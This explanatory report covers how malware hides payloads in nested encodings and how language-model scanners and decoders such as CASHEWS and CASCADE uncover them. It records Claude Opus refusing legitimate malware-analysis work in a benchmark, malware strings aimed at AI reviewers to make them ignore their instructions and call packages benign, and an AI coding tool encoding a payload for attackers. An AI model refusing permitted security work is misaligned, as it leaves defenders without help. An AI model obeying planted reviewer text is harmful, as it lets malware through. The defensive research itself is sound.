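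These figures don't carry over to a malware investigation. All the programs came from the 20 models, so the classifier would wrongly attribute any code written by a person or a newer model to one of those 20. The programs were also ordinary web software. Tihanyi and colleagues report that obfuscation reduced accuracy, and they warn that someone could deliberately imitate a model's style.

Nested encoding makes attribution harder still. Base64 always turns the same script into the same text, so the encoded text contains no clue about whether a person, an old obfuscation tool or a language model produced the layers. An investigator can examine the style of the decoded payload, but the payload and its layers may have different origins. An attacker could have a model write a password stealer and then encode it with the kind of ready-made tool described in the previous section.

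Evidence of what the attacker asked a model to do is much stronger than evidence from the code's style. Two of the families in Google's report, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, send requests to Gemini while they run, so investigators don't have to infer from style that they use a model. It is also good evidence if a model's provider can match a payload to a request in its records, but most investigators have only the file.

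### The closest case to an AI-written nested encoding

Microsoft's *AI vs AI detecting an AI obfuscated phishing campaign* (2025) describes emails that attackers sent from a small company's hacked account in August 2025. The attachment looked like a PDF but was an SVG, a type of image file that can contain JavaScript. It began with the code for an invisible business chart. The attackers had encoded the payload as a long sequence of business words such as "revenue", "risk" and "shares". A script in the file converted these words in several steps into instructions and sent the victim to a phishing site.

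This encoding avoids some of the usual warning signs because a list of English words doesn't look like Base64. Ordinary decoders also can't decode it. But the file still had to include a loader, like any other encoded payload. An analyst could recover the instructions by following the loader script, which turned the words into code.

Microsoft suspected that a language model had helped write the code, and its own AI tool, Security Copilot, rated this as highly likely. The signs listed in the analysis included long descriptive names with random endings, formal comments, and a structure more elaborate than the task required. Obfuscation tools can also produce random names, and a thorough programmer can write elaborate code. Microsoft gives no error rate for Security Copilot on this kind of question, and nobody has confirmed the answer, so the evidence shows only that a model likely helped.

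Microsoft's email filter blocked the campaign despite the disguise, partly because the messages had the same sender and recipient and the link led to a known phishing domain. The obfuscation itself also counted as a warning sign.

### Does AI make nested encoding more common, cheaper or obsolete?

There is no good evidence that AI has made nested encoding more common. ThreatDown's *Has AI changed malicious script obfuscation techniques?* lists nested layers among the standard methods that predate AI, and says the extent of AI's use in obfuscation is "hidden from us". Google's report classifies four malware families by how they use AI for disguise. Two contain decoy code, one changes its own code while running, and one requests code that helps it avoid detection. None of the entries mentions nested encoding, although the last two are broad enough to include it.

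No published case appears to establish that attackers used a nested encoding written by a model. In the Mexican government breach, Claude Code encoded a payload in Base64 on request, but MITRE mentions only one encoding. Codex produced Base64 inside Base64 for a Windows user, but the result was a harmless desktop notification. There may be cases that nobody has recognised, because it is hard to tell from an encoded string who or what wrote it.

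AI also does little to make repeated Base64 encoding easier. A short loop can add twenty layers to a small script in less than a second, while asking a model to do it costs money and risks a mistake in a long string. A model is more useful for inventing an unusual encoding, like the one that uses business words, or for writing a different loader for each victim. That could cause problems for decoders that try only known methods, but it would not help much against an analyst who reads the loader.

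Attackers still use nested encoding, as they did in the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, years after language models had learned to rewrite code. *CASHEWS* reports that attackers also use dense obfuscation against AI reviewers, because it can fill up the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. Code rewritten to look plausible would be a poor substitute against a reviewer that is good at understanding ordinary code.

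Attackers will probably choose between rewriting malicious code and hiding it based on the checks they expect. Rewriting becomes more attractive if a registry scans for loaders and long strings, while hiding the code may work better if an AI model reads every line. Attackers can also do both by putting a small loader among thousands of lines of believable code. A decoding loop can still recover the loader's payload, but a person who reads only part of the package may never reach the loader.

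## Tests of whether language models can read encoded code

How well encoding hides code from an AI reviewer depends on whether the reviewer can decode it. Researchers usually test this by hiding something in a program and asking a model to find it.

### One address hidden twelve ways

For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) took 336 harmless JavaScript programs from a public collection of algorithms and put an IP address (the numeric address of a computer on a network) in each one. They then made twelve altered versions of each program, which gave 4,368 files including the originals.

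One alteration used Base64, one renamed variables, one added code that never runs, and one restructured the program with an obfuscation tool. Two more encrypted the address, one with XOR and the other with AES-256, a strong modern cipher. The last six combined one of these ciphers with renaming, added code or restructuring. Every encrypted version contained the key and the decryption function, so a reader had everything needed to recover the address.

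Five models received the same prompt, which asked whether the code contained an IP address. They could answer yes, no or don't know, and had to give the address if they said yes. The prompt allowed only a short answer in a fixed format, and the models had no tools. This is how often they said yes:

| Change to the program | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok-2 | Command-R7B |
|---|---|---|
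| None | 100% | 100% |
| Base64 | 100% | 99% |
| Renamed variables | 100% | 98% |
| Added code | 100% | 95% |
| Restructuring | 100% | 0% |
| Encryption, alone or combined | Almost never | Almost never |

The paper's overall totals for Grok-2 and Command-R7B are lower than these percentages imply, so their figures are only approximate.

Undoing XOR takes one small calculation per character, while undoing AES-256 takes 14 rounds of calculation on each 16-byte block. The models failed about equally on both, which suggests that they weren't attempting either calculation. Morales and colleagues conclude that models lack the reasoning needed to follow a decryption routine, but their prompt left the models no room to write out their working.

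Working step by step does help models with another kind of obfuscation, which scrambles the order in which a program's parts run. In *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks*, Mohseni, Baskar and colleagues (2026) guided models through such programs this way. Compared with a simple prompt, this improved GPT-5's reconstruction of the program's structure by about 16% on average.

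The models in the Morales test also rarely answered "don't know", though that would have been reasonable for most of the 2,688 encrypted files. GPT-4 Turbo gave that answer 37 times in the whole test and Claude 94 times, while Gemini and Grok never did. For files that did contain an address, the models mostly answered "no", which is worse for a reviewer than "don't know".

### The address that wasn't there

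One wrong answer, 192.168.17.101, appeared 206 times. Addresses that start with 192.168 belong to private networks, such as those in homes and offices, so a security team that trusted this answer might investigate one of its own machines. Morales and colleagues think models produce a familiar kind of address when they can't decode the real one.

Nearly all of these answers must have come from Gemini, which invented something in 4.8% of its answers, compared with at most 0.23% for any other model. Gemini's totals also cast doubt on the idea that encryption caused the problem. It answered yes about 1,678 times, almost exactly the number of unencrypted files (1,680), and about 12% of those answers gave a wrong address. If the table is right, Gemini detected that these unencrypted files contained an address but often misread it.

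Misreading a single Base64 character could produce such an error. For example, `MTkyLjE2OC4xMy4xMDE=` decodes to 192.168.13.101, but changing `My4x` to `Ny4x` gives 192.168.17.101. Both addresses look valid, so a reader couldn't detect the error from the answer alone.

The test has other limits. Every file contained an address, so a model that always output "yes" would have had a perfect detection rate. The researchers acknowledge that the models date from 2024 and 2025 and that newer versions have replaced some of them. None of the files had Base64 inside Base64, and no model could run a decoder.

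### Newer models and more steps

Leading models can now easily decode a single layer of Base64. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a study of messages hidden in text, included a control test with 87 messages in ordinary Base64. Claude recovered 86 of them, and GPT and Gemini each recovered all 87.

Models still struggle with several decoding steps in a row. For *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*, Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 634 real malicious scripts, 251 of them from November 2025 to March 2026 and the rest from 2015 to 2017. Two security experts listed the web addresses, domains, IP addresses and files that could be worked out from each script alone. Ten models then tried to find these items without running the scripts. Their prompt, unlike the Morales prompt, asked for an analysis before the answer.

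OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which had the highest overall score, found 62.4% of the items, and 68.6% of the items it reported were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have no score because they refused to analyse the scripts. The table shows the share of items found by GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small open model, Qwen3-8B:

| What it takes to recover the item | Items | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-8B |
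|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading it in the script | 858 | 91.7% | 89.4% | 66.9% |
| One step of joining or reordering text | 230 | 90.9% | 88.3% | 27.8% |
| One decoding step | 85 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| Two steps of either kind | 156 | 69.9% | 69.2% | 2.6% |
| Three or more steps | 21 | 19.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Following the script's own logic | 1,230 | 35.4% | 46.1% | 1.5% |

If GPT-5.6 Terra had an independent 82.4% chance of getting each step right, it would recover 68% of items after two steps and 56% after three. Its actual result for two steps is close to this. Its result for three or more steps is far worse, at four of 21 items, but that is a small sample.

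There is even less evidence on nested encoding. Only six items required two or more decoding steps with no joining or reordering, too few to estimate a success rate. GPT-5.6 Terra found one of them and Gemini found none.

The averages may also overstate how well the models would do on new malware. In the older scripts, GPT-5.6 Terra found 86.1% of the items that needed one or more standard steps, compared with only 33% to 59% in the recent scripts, depending on the language. The older collection has been public for years, so the model may have seen it in training. Many of the recent scripts are also much longer.

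Kim and colleagues sorted the items into these groups with an ordinary decoding program. The program could recover all 492 items in the four middle rows, and GPT-5.6 Terra found about 80% of them. The last row contains the items that the program couldn't recover. The model still found about a third of those, including roughly half of the 143 items hidden by nested encoding or compression that the program's fixed methods couldn't undo.

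The decoder had an easier task because it only had to produce text containing the item, while the model also had to pick the item out. Still, each found items the other missed, which is a good reason to use them together.

### Why calling a decoder is different

A language model without tools decodes Base64 by predicting the decoded text piece by piece, whereas a Base64 decoder gives the same output every time, however strange the hidden text is. Common words and function names are easier to predict than unusual text, such as a random file name or an attacker's address, which is usually what a reviewer needs.

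The mistakes can be hard to spot. Kim and colleagues found that the leading models' errors were often close copies of real items, for instance `sports.ca` in place of `24sports.ca`. The small models made cruder mistakes, such as copying example addresses from their instructions.

A model decoding a long string will almost certainly make an error. The encoded string in LiteLLM's .pth file had about 8,600 groups of four characters. A model that decoded each group correctly 99.9% of the time would have less than one chance in 5,000 of getting the whole string right. Many mistakes wouldn't change the overall meaning, but a single one could change the address where the malware sends passwords.

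A wrong bit in zlib-compressed data can make everything after it unreadable, whereas a wrong character in plain Base64 damages only the text nearby. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tested whether 15 open models could carry out compression methods themselves. Models with up to 3.8 billion parameters scored near zero. A single bookkeeping error during compression could ruin a result. The models usually did better at decompressing, where they could use patterns visible in the compressed text, but zlib data wrapped in Base64 has few such patterns.

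A model can avoid this work by calling a decoder, but it has to use the tool well. Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B tools for decoding Base64, reversing text and similar steps. With them, the model found 73% of the items that were already visible, up from 67%, and copied fewer examples from its instructions. But it found fewer of the items that needed standard decoding or joining steps, partly because the extra tool calls led to more unusable answers.

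This model was small and had a short context window, and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment with leading models. No published test appears to compare how well a leading 2026 model reads nested encodings with and without a decoder.

A model can also make a mistake before decoding starts, by miscopying a long string into the tool. *CHASE*, which gives its AI agents a Base64 decoder, a decryption tool and an isolated place to run Python, warns that models tend to invent characters when they handle random-looking strings. It therefore combines some steps into a single tool, so that the model doesn't have to pass such strings between steps.

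### What expert reports add

After decoding the text, the model still has to decide whether the code is malicious. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes IntelGuard, a system that helps with this decision by giving a model explanations from human analysts.

The researchers collected 8,024 pages from 22 security sources and kept the 4,420 that contained malicious code and an expert's explanation of it. A model extracted the code, a description of its behavior, and the expert's reasons for calling it malicious. When IntelGuard checks a new package, it selects the code around sensitive operations, such as opening a network connection, and describes what that code does. It then retrieves similar cases from the collection, and a model compares them with the new code.

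One of the reports concerns an npm package disguised as a tool for Amazon's storage service. During installation, the package read a picture and ran code hidden inside it. The analyst reasoned that a storage tool has no reason to run code from a picture. A similar mismatch between a package's purpose and its behaviour was the main argument in 58% of the 7,889 explanations the researchers analysed. Comparing purpose with behaviour helps with a limitation of static tools, which can detect what code is able to do but have difficulty determining its intent.

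To test IntelGuard on disguised code, the researchers ran 1,041 malicious and 1,019 harmless Python packages through Intensio-Obfuscator, a public tool. The tool replaced names with random 32-character strings, reordered the code and encoded some of the text. IntelGuard classified 96.5% of these packages correctly, compared with 52.82% when GPT-4o mini judged them without the reports.

Calling every package in this sample malicious would have been right 50.5% of the time, and GPT-4o mini did little better. It missed 84.86% of the malicious packages. GPT-4o made the opposite error, flagging 62.12% of the harmless packages as malicious.

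The difference of almost 44 percentage points probably overstates how much the reports help, because IntelGuard also used a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, and selected the relevant code first. SocketAI, a detector that has a model review each file in three stages without expert reports, reached 84.13% on the same packages using GPT-4.1 mini and a smaller model. On unobfuscated packages, IntelGuard scored 99% and GPT-4o mini about 97%.

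The test also provides little evidence about nested encoding, because the obfuscation tool left the calls to sensitive functions in place. A model could still see what the code did if it ignored the random names. When a payload is encoded in Base64, those calls are inside the encoded string. According to Guo, Song and colleagues, SocketAI can't determine what such a string contains and treats it as harmless by default. Expert reports could help a model recognise a familiar loader, but not work out the contents of a particular string.

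### When "Hello, World!" looks malicious

A model that recognises a loader can also wrongly flag harmless code as malicious. Wyss, Tassio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, created a package update that passed a heavily obfuscated string to `eval`. The hidden code only displayed "Hello, World!", but GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash all classified the update as malicious.

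On real packages, the same three models caught all 209 malicious samples. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 8 of 2,000 ordinary updates, and Gemini flagged 75. The "Hello, World!" result doesn't mean that models constantly raise false alarms, since few ordinary updates look like that example.

It is unclear how the models reached their correct answers. Wyss and colleagues report that the models often cited heavy obfuscation as a sign of malice and described only superficially what the obfuscated code did. Judging code by its obfuscation correctly flags malware, but it also flags harmless programs obfuscated the same way.

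The researchers also had GPT-4o check 7,661 updates to popular npm packages as they came out. It flagged seven, and six of these involved obfuscated code. Two were in a package that checked whether users had paid for a licence, and four were in one that downloaded videos from social media. The researchers found nothing explicitly malicious in any of them, but they thought the video package deserved a closer look.

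Claude made the opposite mistake when it first judged the LiteLLM malware harmless. In both cases, the model judged the string by its encoding without knowing what it contained. Flagging an encoded string is reasonable if it leads someone to decode it, but a system that automatically blocks every flagged package would also block harmless ones, such as a package containing an encoded "Hello, World!".

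### What to ask a model to do

A reviewer should ask the model to decode the string with a program and show the result before giving a verdict. Kim and colleagues instructed their tools that "guessed decodings are not acceptable", a line worth copying. The program should read the string directly from the file so that the model doesn't have to retype it, and should never run the decoded output. Another option is to decode the file before the model sees it, as *CASHEWS* does.

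The model should save the output of each layer along with the command that produced it. A reviewer can then repeat any step, and a later mistake doesn't mean starting again. If the model reports an address or a file name, the reviewer can search for it in the saved output. This takes seconds and would expose an invented address like 192.168.17.101. If the malware builds an address from several pieces, as some does, the model should show the pieces and how they fit together.

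It is worth asking whether the code is malicious only after it has been decoded. The question should include what the package is supposed to do, because most of the expert explanations in IntelGuard's collection relied on that. The model should also point to the decoded lines that support its answer.

The reviewer should accept "could not decode" as an answer from the model, but treat the review as unfinished. The review is also unfinished if the model refuses, as Claude Opus did with the malicious scripts, or stops partway through. A refusal is a reason for a person to look at the file, because some malware includes text meant to disrupt AI scanners (Schneier, 2026, *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*).

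## CASHEWS, a tool that decodes code before an AI reviews it

CASHEWS is a program that decodes and shortens JavaScript files from npm packages before a language model checks them for malware. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Socket, a company that sells package scanning, described it in September 2026. They illustrate the need for it with a malicious package whose payload was in a file too long for many models to read, and a harmless package that a model flagged because it contained Base64 code.

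### A payload of 1.3 million numbers

On 4 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of ai-sdk-ollama, an npm package that lets JavaScript programs use language models running on the user's own computer. The attack was part of a campaign called Miasma, whose malware steals publishing credentials and uses them to infect more packages. *CASHEWS* puts the package's downloads at more than 100,000 a week. *Trojanized ai-sdk-ollama Delivers Miasma, a Self-Replicating npm Worm via binding.gyp* (Kim and Kennedy, 2026) and *Miasma npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026) both give a much lower figure of 120,000 a month.

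The malicious 4.5 MB file is almost entirely a list of 1,338,787 whole numbers. Each number stands for one character, and the attackers had also shifted every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In another package from the campaign, the list starts with 40, 103, 121 and 101, the codes for `(gye`. Moving each letter 20 places forward gives `(asy`, the start of `(async`, a common opening in JavaScript. Two versions of ai-sdk-ollama published six seconds apart used different shifts, so a signature written for one list wouldn't match the other.

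Undoing the shift reveals a script with two encrypted blocks and the keys to both. The smaller block downloads a program called Bun, which then runs the larger block, a 668 kB credential stealer.

Most of the file's size comes from these layers. The attackers wrote the encrypted blocks in hexadecimal, which takes two characters per byte, and in this form the stealer makes up nearly all of the 1.3 million characters. They then replaced each character with a number and a comma, which together average about 3.4 characters. The file is therefore almost seven times as large as the stealer inside it.

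Language models read text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Unusual text splits into more tokens. *CASHEWS* counts two tokens for "Hello World" but six for `_0x50e6`, a typical name from an obfuscation tool. One such tool turned a six-token command that displays "Hello World!" into 790 tokens.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. OpenAI lists a context window of 400,000 tokens for *GPT-5 nano* and a maximum input of 922,000 for *GPT-5.6 Luna*. Even at one token per number, the list in ai-sdk-ollama would be too long for either model. A scanner then has to split the file, cut it short or skip it. *Taint-Based Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025) warns that cutting can remove the malicious part, especially when attackers have spread it over several files.

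Most packages are much smaller. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) measured 17,151 npm packages and found that 90% had fewer than about 147,000 tokens of JavaScript. It adds that an AI agent can search a larger package piece by piece. But attackers choose the length of their own files, so typical package sizes offer little reassurance.

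### A harmless string that looked malicious

The harmless package, @kittycad/lib, contains a Base64 string that starts with `Lyogcm9sbH`. In the forum post *Prevent base64 encoding on react sample application*, a developer whose sample web application was flagged as obfuscated asked about a string that starts the same way. The post includes a longer excerpt of that string, which decodes to code that begins with the comment `/* rollup-plugin-web-worker-loader */`.

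This is the name of a build tool that, according to npm's *rollup-plugin-web-worker-loader*, takes scripts meant to run in the background and embeds them in the main file as Base64 by default. The string in @kittycad/lib most likely came from the same tool, though an attacker could copy the comment. The model that flagged the package reacted to the presence of embedded code, much as other models reacted to the encoded "Hello, World!" in the previous section.

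### How the decoding loop works

CASHEWS uses a decoding loop, like the general recursive decoder described earlier, but its loop works on the program's structure instead of searching for long strings. It doesn't use a language model for any of the decoding.

1. A parser turns the code into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of the program fit together, such as which value goes into which function.
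2. Nine specialised decoders search the tree, each for its own kind of pattern, and propose replacements.
3. CASHEWS writes the replacements into the code. If two of them overlap, a fixed order of priority decides between them.
4. The loop starts again with the new code. It stops when no decoder proposes a change or when it reaches a limit, such as 20 rounds.

A harmless command shows why the loop has to repeat. In JavaScript, `console.log("hello")` displays the word hello, and `atob` decodes Base64. Suppose someone encodes the command and splits the result into two pieces:

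| Round | Code at the start of the round | What the decoders do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `eval(atob("Y29uc29sZS5sb2" + "coImhlbGxvIik="))` | Join the two pieces |
| 2 | `eval(atob("Y29uc29sZS5sb2coImhlbGxvIik="))` | Decode the Base64 |
| 3 | `console.log("hello")`, now visible as code | Find nothing more to change |

In round 1, the Base64 decoder has no complete string to work on, because each piece has 14 characters and the split falls in the middle of a four-character group. The syntax tree shows that the plus sign joins two fixed strings, so another decoder can join them without running the program. That gives the Base64 decoder a complete string in round 2.

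Five of the nine decoders do this kind of tidying. For example, one replaces a variable with its value if the value never changes, which helps when attackers have split a string across many variables. The other four undo particular disguises: shuffled lists of strings, character numbers with shifted letters, AES encryption with the key in the file, and Base64 or hexadecimal. These four closely match the layers in ai-sdk-ollama, which makes them useful against similar attacks but is little evidence of how the tool would handle a new disguise.

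Some common forms of nesting could also stop the loop. None of the nine decoders handles compressed data, and *CASHEWS* describes a malicious package, regve, whose payload stayed hidden because the attackers had compressed it before encoding it. The Base64 decoder also replaces a string only if the result is valid JavaScript. This works for a script within a script, but if a string was encoded more than once, the decoder might reject the first result because it is still encoded. The researchers don't report a separate test of this.

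### Why some of the code has to run

Some strings are hard to recover without running part of the program. *CASCADE* (Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Google's decoding tool, shows this with a harmless program that displays "Hello World!". The tool obfuscator.io hides the program's text in a list of mostly meaningless strings. Counting from zero, `log` is item 8 and `Hello World!` is item 12. With simplified names, the display command becomes `console[getString(438)](getString(442))`.

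The function `getString` subtracts 437 from its input, so the command retrieves items 1 and 5. These are the right items only after the program's setup code has moved the first item to the end of the list seven times. After each move, the setup code calculates a total from numbers in the strings and checks it to determine when to stop.

CASHEWS gets the right strings by running the setup code and the lookup function, but not the rest of the program. Because an attacker may have written this code, CASHEWS runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The sandbox limits the setup code to five seconds and 64 MiB of memory, and allows at most 2,000 different lookups per file. Likhith counted 2,306 encrypted strings in the stealer from the Miasma campaign, so CASHEWS could reach the lookup limit before recovering them all.

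### Extraction, slicing and shortening

A decoded file may still be too long. JavaScript developers often use a program called a bundler to combine their own code with other people's packages into one file. CASHEWS recognises the output of six common bundlers and separates the original modules. It also extracts any decoded string that is itself a program. The researchers call each piece a unit. If the same library appears in thousands of packages, a scanner can check it once and reuse the verdict.

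The next step, slicing, removes code that doesn't affect sensitive operations, such as opening a network connection. CASHEWS first removes functions that the program can never reach, then works backwards from the sensitive operations to find the code that affects them. If a program sends a password to a website, for instance, the slice would keep the lines that read the password and build the address, but not an unrelated function that formats dates.

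A slicing mistake could remove the malware itself, so CASHEWS keeps the original code when it can't slice it safely, either because it finds no sensitive operation or because the code can still run text as a program. It also skips slicing for very complex files. As a result, it sliced only 27.3% of the large files in the researchers' test.

Finally, CASHEWS replaces very long names with short ones such as `var_1` and cuts the middle out of long strings and lists. It keeps the first 48 and last 8 characters of a long web address, because the site's name may be important evidence. Shortening can also break up messages aimed at the AI reviewer. In one example, CASHEWS removes most of the middle of a string written to make the model ignore its instructions and describe the package as benign.

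Shortening the code can help even when decoding has failed. After CASHEWS cut the undecoded string out of regve, the maliciousness score from the model DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 0.3 to 0.9. The model reached the right verdict without the string's decoded contents. A similar cut in a harmless package could leave a model with only the suspicious-looking loader to score.

### What the tests measured

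The researchers collected 4,884 JavaScript files from npm packages published between January 2025 and July 2026, half of them malicious. They focused on the 512 files with more than 25,000 tokens, of which 166 were malicious and 346 harmless.

GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each reviewed the files in two workflows. In the simpler one, the model received a single prompt to assess how malicious the file was. The other was based on SocketAI, the three-stage detector from the previous section, in which the model gives a verdict, criticises it and then chooses the best report.

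Each model saw the original files and the versions that CASHEWS had processed. In a third condition, if a processed file was still too long, CASHEWS sent only the three units with the most sensitive operations and sources of private data. These are the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash with a single prompt:

| What the model received | Malware missed | Harmless files flagged | Files read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
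| Original file | 34.3% | 0.0% | 69.7% | $4.67 |
| Processed file | 24.1% | 0.3% | 78.5% | $4.34 |
| Processed file, or its top three units if too long | 15.7% | 0.9% | 100% | $9.34 |

The number of malware files missed fell from 57 of 166 to 40 and then to 26, while false alarms rose from zero to one and then to three. The total drop in missed malware, 18.6 percentage points, was the largest in the study. Across both workflows and all three models, the share of files read rose from 69.1–85.7% to 98.8–100%.

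SocketAI's extra stages cost three to eight times as much as a single prompt. On the original files, they reduced the share of malware that the two OpenAI models missed but raised DeepSeek's from 34.3% to 40.4%. According to *CASHEWS*, the stages made sense for the weaker models of a few years ago. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (2024) tested an early version of the workflow with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

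### Where the improvement came from

The researchers counted every unread file as harmless because a registry couldn't check them all by hand. This is realistic, but it means CASHEWS can reduce missed malware just by making more files short enough for the model to read, even if it gets no better at judging them.

An appendix helps separate the two effects by comparing verdicts before and after processing, apparently only for files that the models could read both times. With a single prompt, the three models together caught malware in 27 cases they had previously missed but missed it in 18 they had previously caught, a net gain of nine. The total gain from processing in this workflow was about 46, so roughly four-fifths of it must have come from files that had been too long to read.

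The gain therefore depends on how many files a scanner skipped before decoding. With a single prompt, each of the three models read about 70% of the original files, even though GPT-5.6 Luna accepts more than twice as many tokens as GPT-5 nano. The number of unread files is about the same as the number of files with more than 250,000 tokens. OpenAI doubles Luna's input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so the researchers may have set a limit near that point to control costs.

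Luna read 85.7% of the original files in the three-stage workflow, more than any other combination. It also gained the least from CASHEWS, with missed malware falling by 7.8 points. For a scanner that already accepts long files, the improvement will probably be closer to 7.8 points than to the 18.6 in the table.

The researchers built CASHEWS partly because of false alarms on harmless files such as @kittycad/lib, but the tool didn't reduce false alarms overall. The models flagged at most 1.2% of the large harmless files before processing, and processing didn't lower the rate in any combination.

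### What decoding added

Decoding changed 89.1% of the large files but reduced their length by a median of only 0.3%. It was also the slowest step measured, taking a median of about 18 seconds. Shortening long names and strings reduced length by a median of 19.3% in under a second.

But length is a poor measure of decoding's effect, because a decoded string can be as long as the encoded one. Decoding makes the later steps possible, since CASHEWS can't extract a program or trace a network connection that is still inside an encoded string. It can also change a model's verdict. In the three-stage workflow, DeepSeek first classified an add-on for the automation tool n8n as "likely a legitimate commercial library for Google Ads". After CASHEWS decoded the add-on's shuffled list of strings, the model identified a function called `validateLicense` that was sending system information and licence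 credentials to an outside address.

*CASHEWS* also distinguishes between detecting malware and understanding it. A model can flag ai-sdk-ollama from a shortened version of the file, because a program that decodes and runs a huge list of numbers already looks suspicious. Finding out what the malware does requires decoding it, and someone who has installed the package needs to know this to work out which passwords and keys to replace.

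### Results on all files and the cost

The benefits were less clear for the whole collection. The models could read between 96.7% and 98.5% of all 4,884 original files, so there was little room for improvement. With CASHEWS and the three-unit fallback, the rate of missed malware fell by less than one percentage point in three of the six combinations of model and workflow, and rose in the other three. For Luna in the three-stage workflow, it rose from 9.5% to 13.1%.

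That is nearly 90 more missed files, even though Luna did better on the large ones, so it must have missed about 100 more among files of 25,000 tokens or fewer. The researchers don't explain why, but CASHEWS removes comments as well as code, and some of what it removed may have helped the model recognise malware. They say the tool is mainly for large files and that using it on everything would raise costs and worsen detection.

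The researchers report that CASHEWS cut costs on large files by 34.6%, even after counting the computer it runs on. That saving doesn't apply to the fallback, which gave the best detection. With a single prompt, the fallback doubled DeepSeek's cost and nearly doubled Luna's, because the models read files they had skipped before. DeepSeek still cost less than two cents per large file.

Prices for AI models also change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% in July. The researchers' figures already include this cut. OpenAI now charges half as much per input token for the model's successor, GPT-6 Luna. Cheaper tokens make the saving less important, but they don't help with a file that exceeds the model's context window.

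### Limitations and Socket's interest

CASHEWS handles one JavaScript file at a time. It wouldn't have worked on LiteLLM's Python packages, and it could miss a payload that attackers split across several packages, as in the attacks AWS described. It also doesn't detect malicious code in compiled programs.

Choosing only three units can leave out the malicious one. The researchers found cases where it ranked fourth, behind harmless units with more sensitive operations. They also acknowledge that attackers who know how CASHEWS works could make it discard the malicious part of a file. The test didn't measure how well the tool works against such attackers, since the files came from packages that people had already identified as malicious.

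All four authors list Socket as an affiliation, and the company funded the work. Its staff labelled the test packages, and the three-stage workflow is based on its own scanner. Socket would benefit from evidence that AI scanning of a whole registry is affordable. The paper reports unfavourable results, including the additional malware missed on smaller files, but an independent test on newer packages would be more convincing.

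### Google's CASCADE

Google's CASCADE uses a language model in the decoding itself. It works on files from obfuscator.io, where the setup code for the shuffled list can be hard to find among thousands of lines. Older tools find it with hand-written rules, which small changes to the code can break. CASCADE uses Gemini to find the setup code instead.

Gemini returns only the numbers of the sections that contain the setup code. CASCADE then runs that code in a sandbox and uses JSIR, a tool for analysing and rewriting JavaScript, to put the recovered strings back into the program. *[RFC] JSIR* says that Google has made JSIR open source and uses it in production.

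Jiang and colleagues kept the model from rewriting the code because one wrong calculation could change what the program does. When they had Gemini 2.5 Pro decode a program that displays "world hello", it output "hello world", even though its reasoning contained the correct order. Restricting the model to finding the setup code also makes its output easy to check, since the relevant functions depend on one another in a known way.

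The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on nearly 3,000 ordinary JavaScript programs, each run through obfuscator.io at four levels of difficulty. The model identified the setup code correctly in 99.56% of the cases where it gave an answer. It gave no answer for 85 of the 11,740 files, mostly because they exceeded its token limit. In a separate test of the decoding step, CASCADE finished within a minute on 98.9% of files and recovered an average of 945 strings and other fixed values per file.

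These results don't show whether CASCADE is better than CASHEWS, because they measure decoding, while the CASHEWS results measure how often a model detects malware. CASCADE's test files also came straight from an unmodified copy of obfuscator.io, while a malware author might change the output by hand.

CASCADE is part of Google's malware detection, which checks millions of JavaScript files a day. To keep costs down, a YARA rule first selects the files that appear to come from obfuscator.io, so Gemini doesn't process files that attackers have disguised with other tools.

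## Watching code as it runs, and payloads that cannot be decoded from the file

CASHEWS and CASCADE recover hidden code without running the whole program. Defenders can also let the malware decode itself and capture the decoded code just before it runs. This works even with unfamiliar encodings, because the attacker's loader undoes them. But someone has to run the program, and some payloads decode only under conditions a test doesn't meet.

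### Why the interpreter needs decoded code

A loader must decode a hidden Python script into valid Python before `exec` can run it, however many layers hide the script. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* makes the same point about Windows scripts, which may go through "several passes of de-obfuscation" but must reach the interpreter as plain code.

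Microsoft uses a harmless PowerShell script that displays "pwnd!" to show why scanning files isn't enough. If an attacker splits the command into pieces or encodes it in Base64, most antivirus programs are updated to reassemble or decode it before they apply their signatures.

The attacker's next step is XOR, which compares each byte with a key byte and produces a 1 wherever their bits differ. With the key 42, "hello" becomes "BOFFE", and applying the key again restores "hello". Microsoft says antivirus programs generally won't emulate this step. Their makers instead write signatures that detect the disguise, and these make up most signatures for malicious scripts. Such a signature raises too many false alarms if the disguise looks too much like ordinary code.

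A signature for the decoded command works however the command was hidden. But the decoded code may still be hard to read, because an interpreter can run code with random variable names and unnecessary steps.

### The Antimalware Scan Interface

The Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) is a part of Windows that lets programs send content to the installed antivirus software for scanning. When a PowerShell script decodes a string and passes it to `Invoke-Expression`, PowerShell's equivalent of `exec`, PowerShell sends the decoded text to AMSI before running it, and the antivirus software returns a verdict.

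In Microsoft's demonstration, someone types an XOR-encoded test script directly into PowerShell, so there is no file to scan. Windows Defender still detects it with the standard signature for the test sample.

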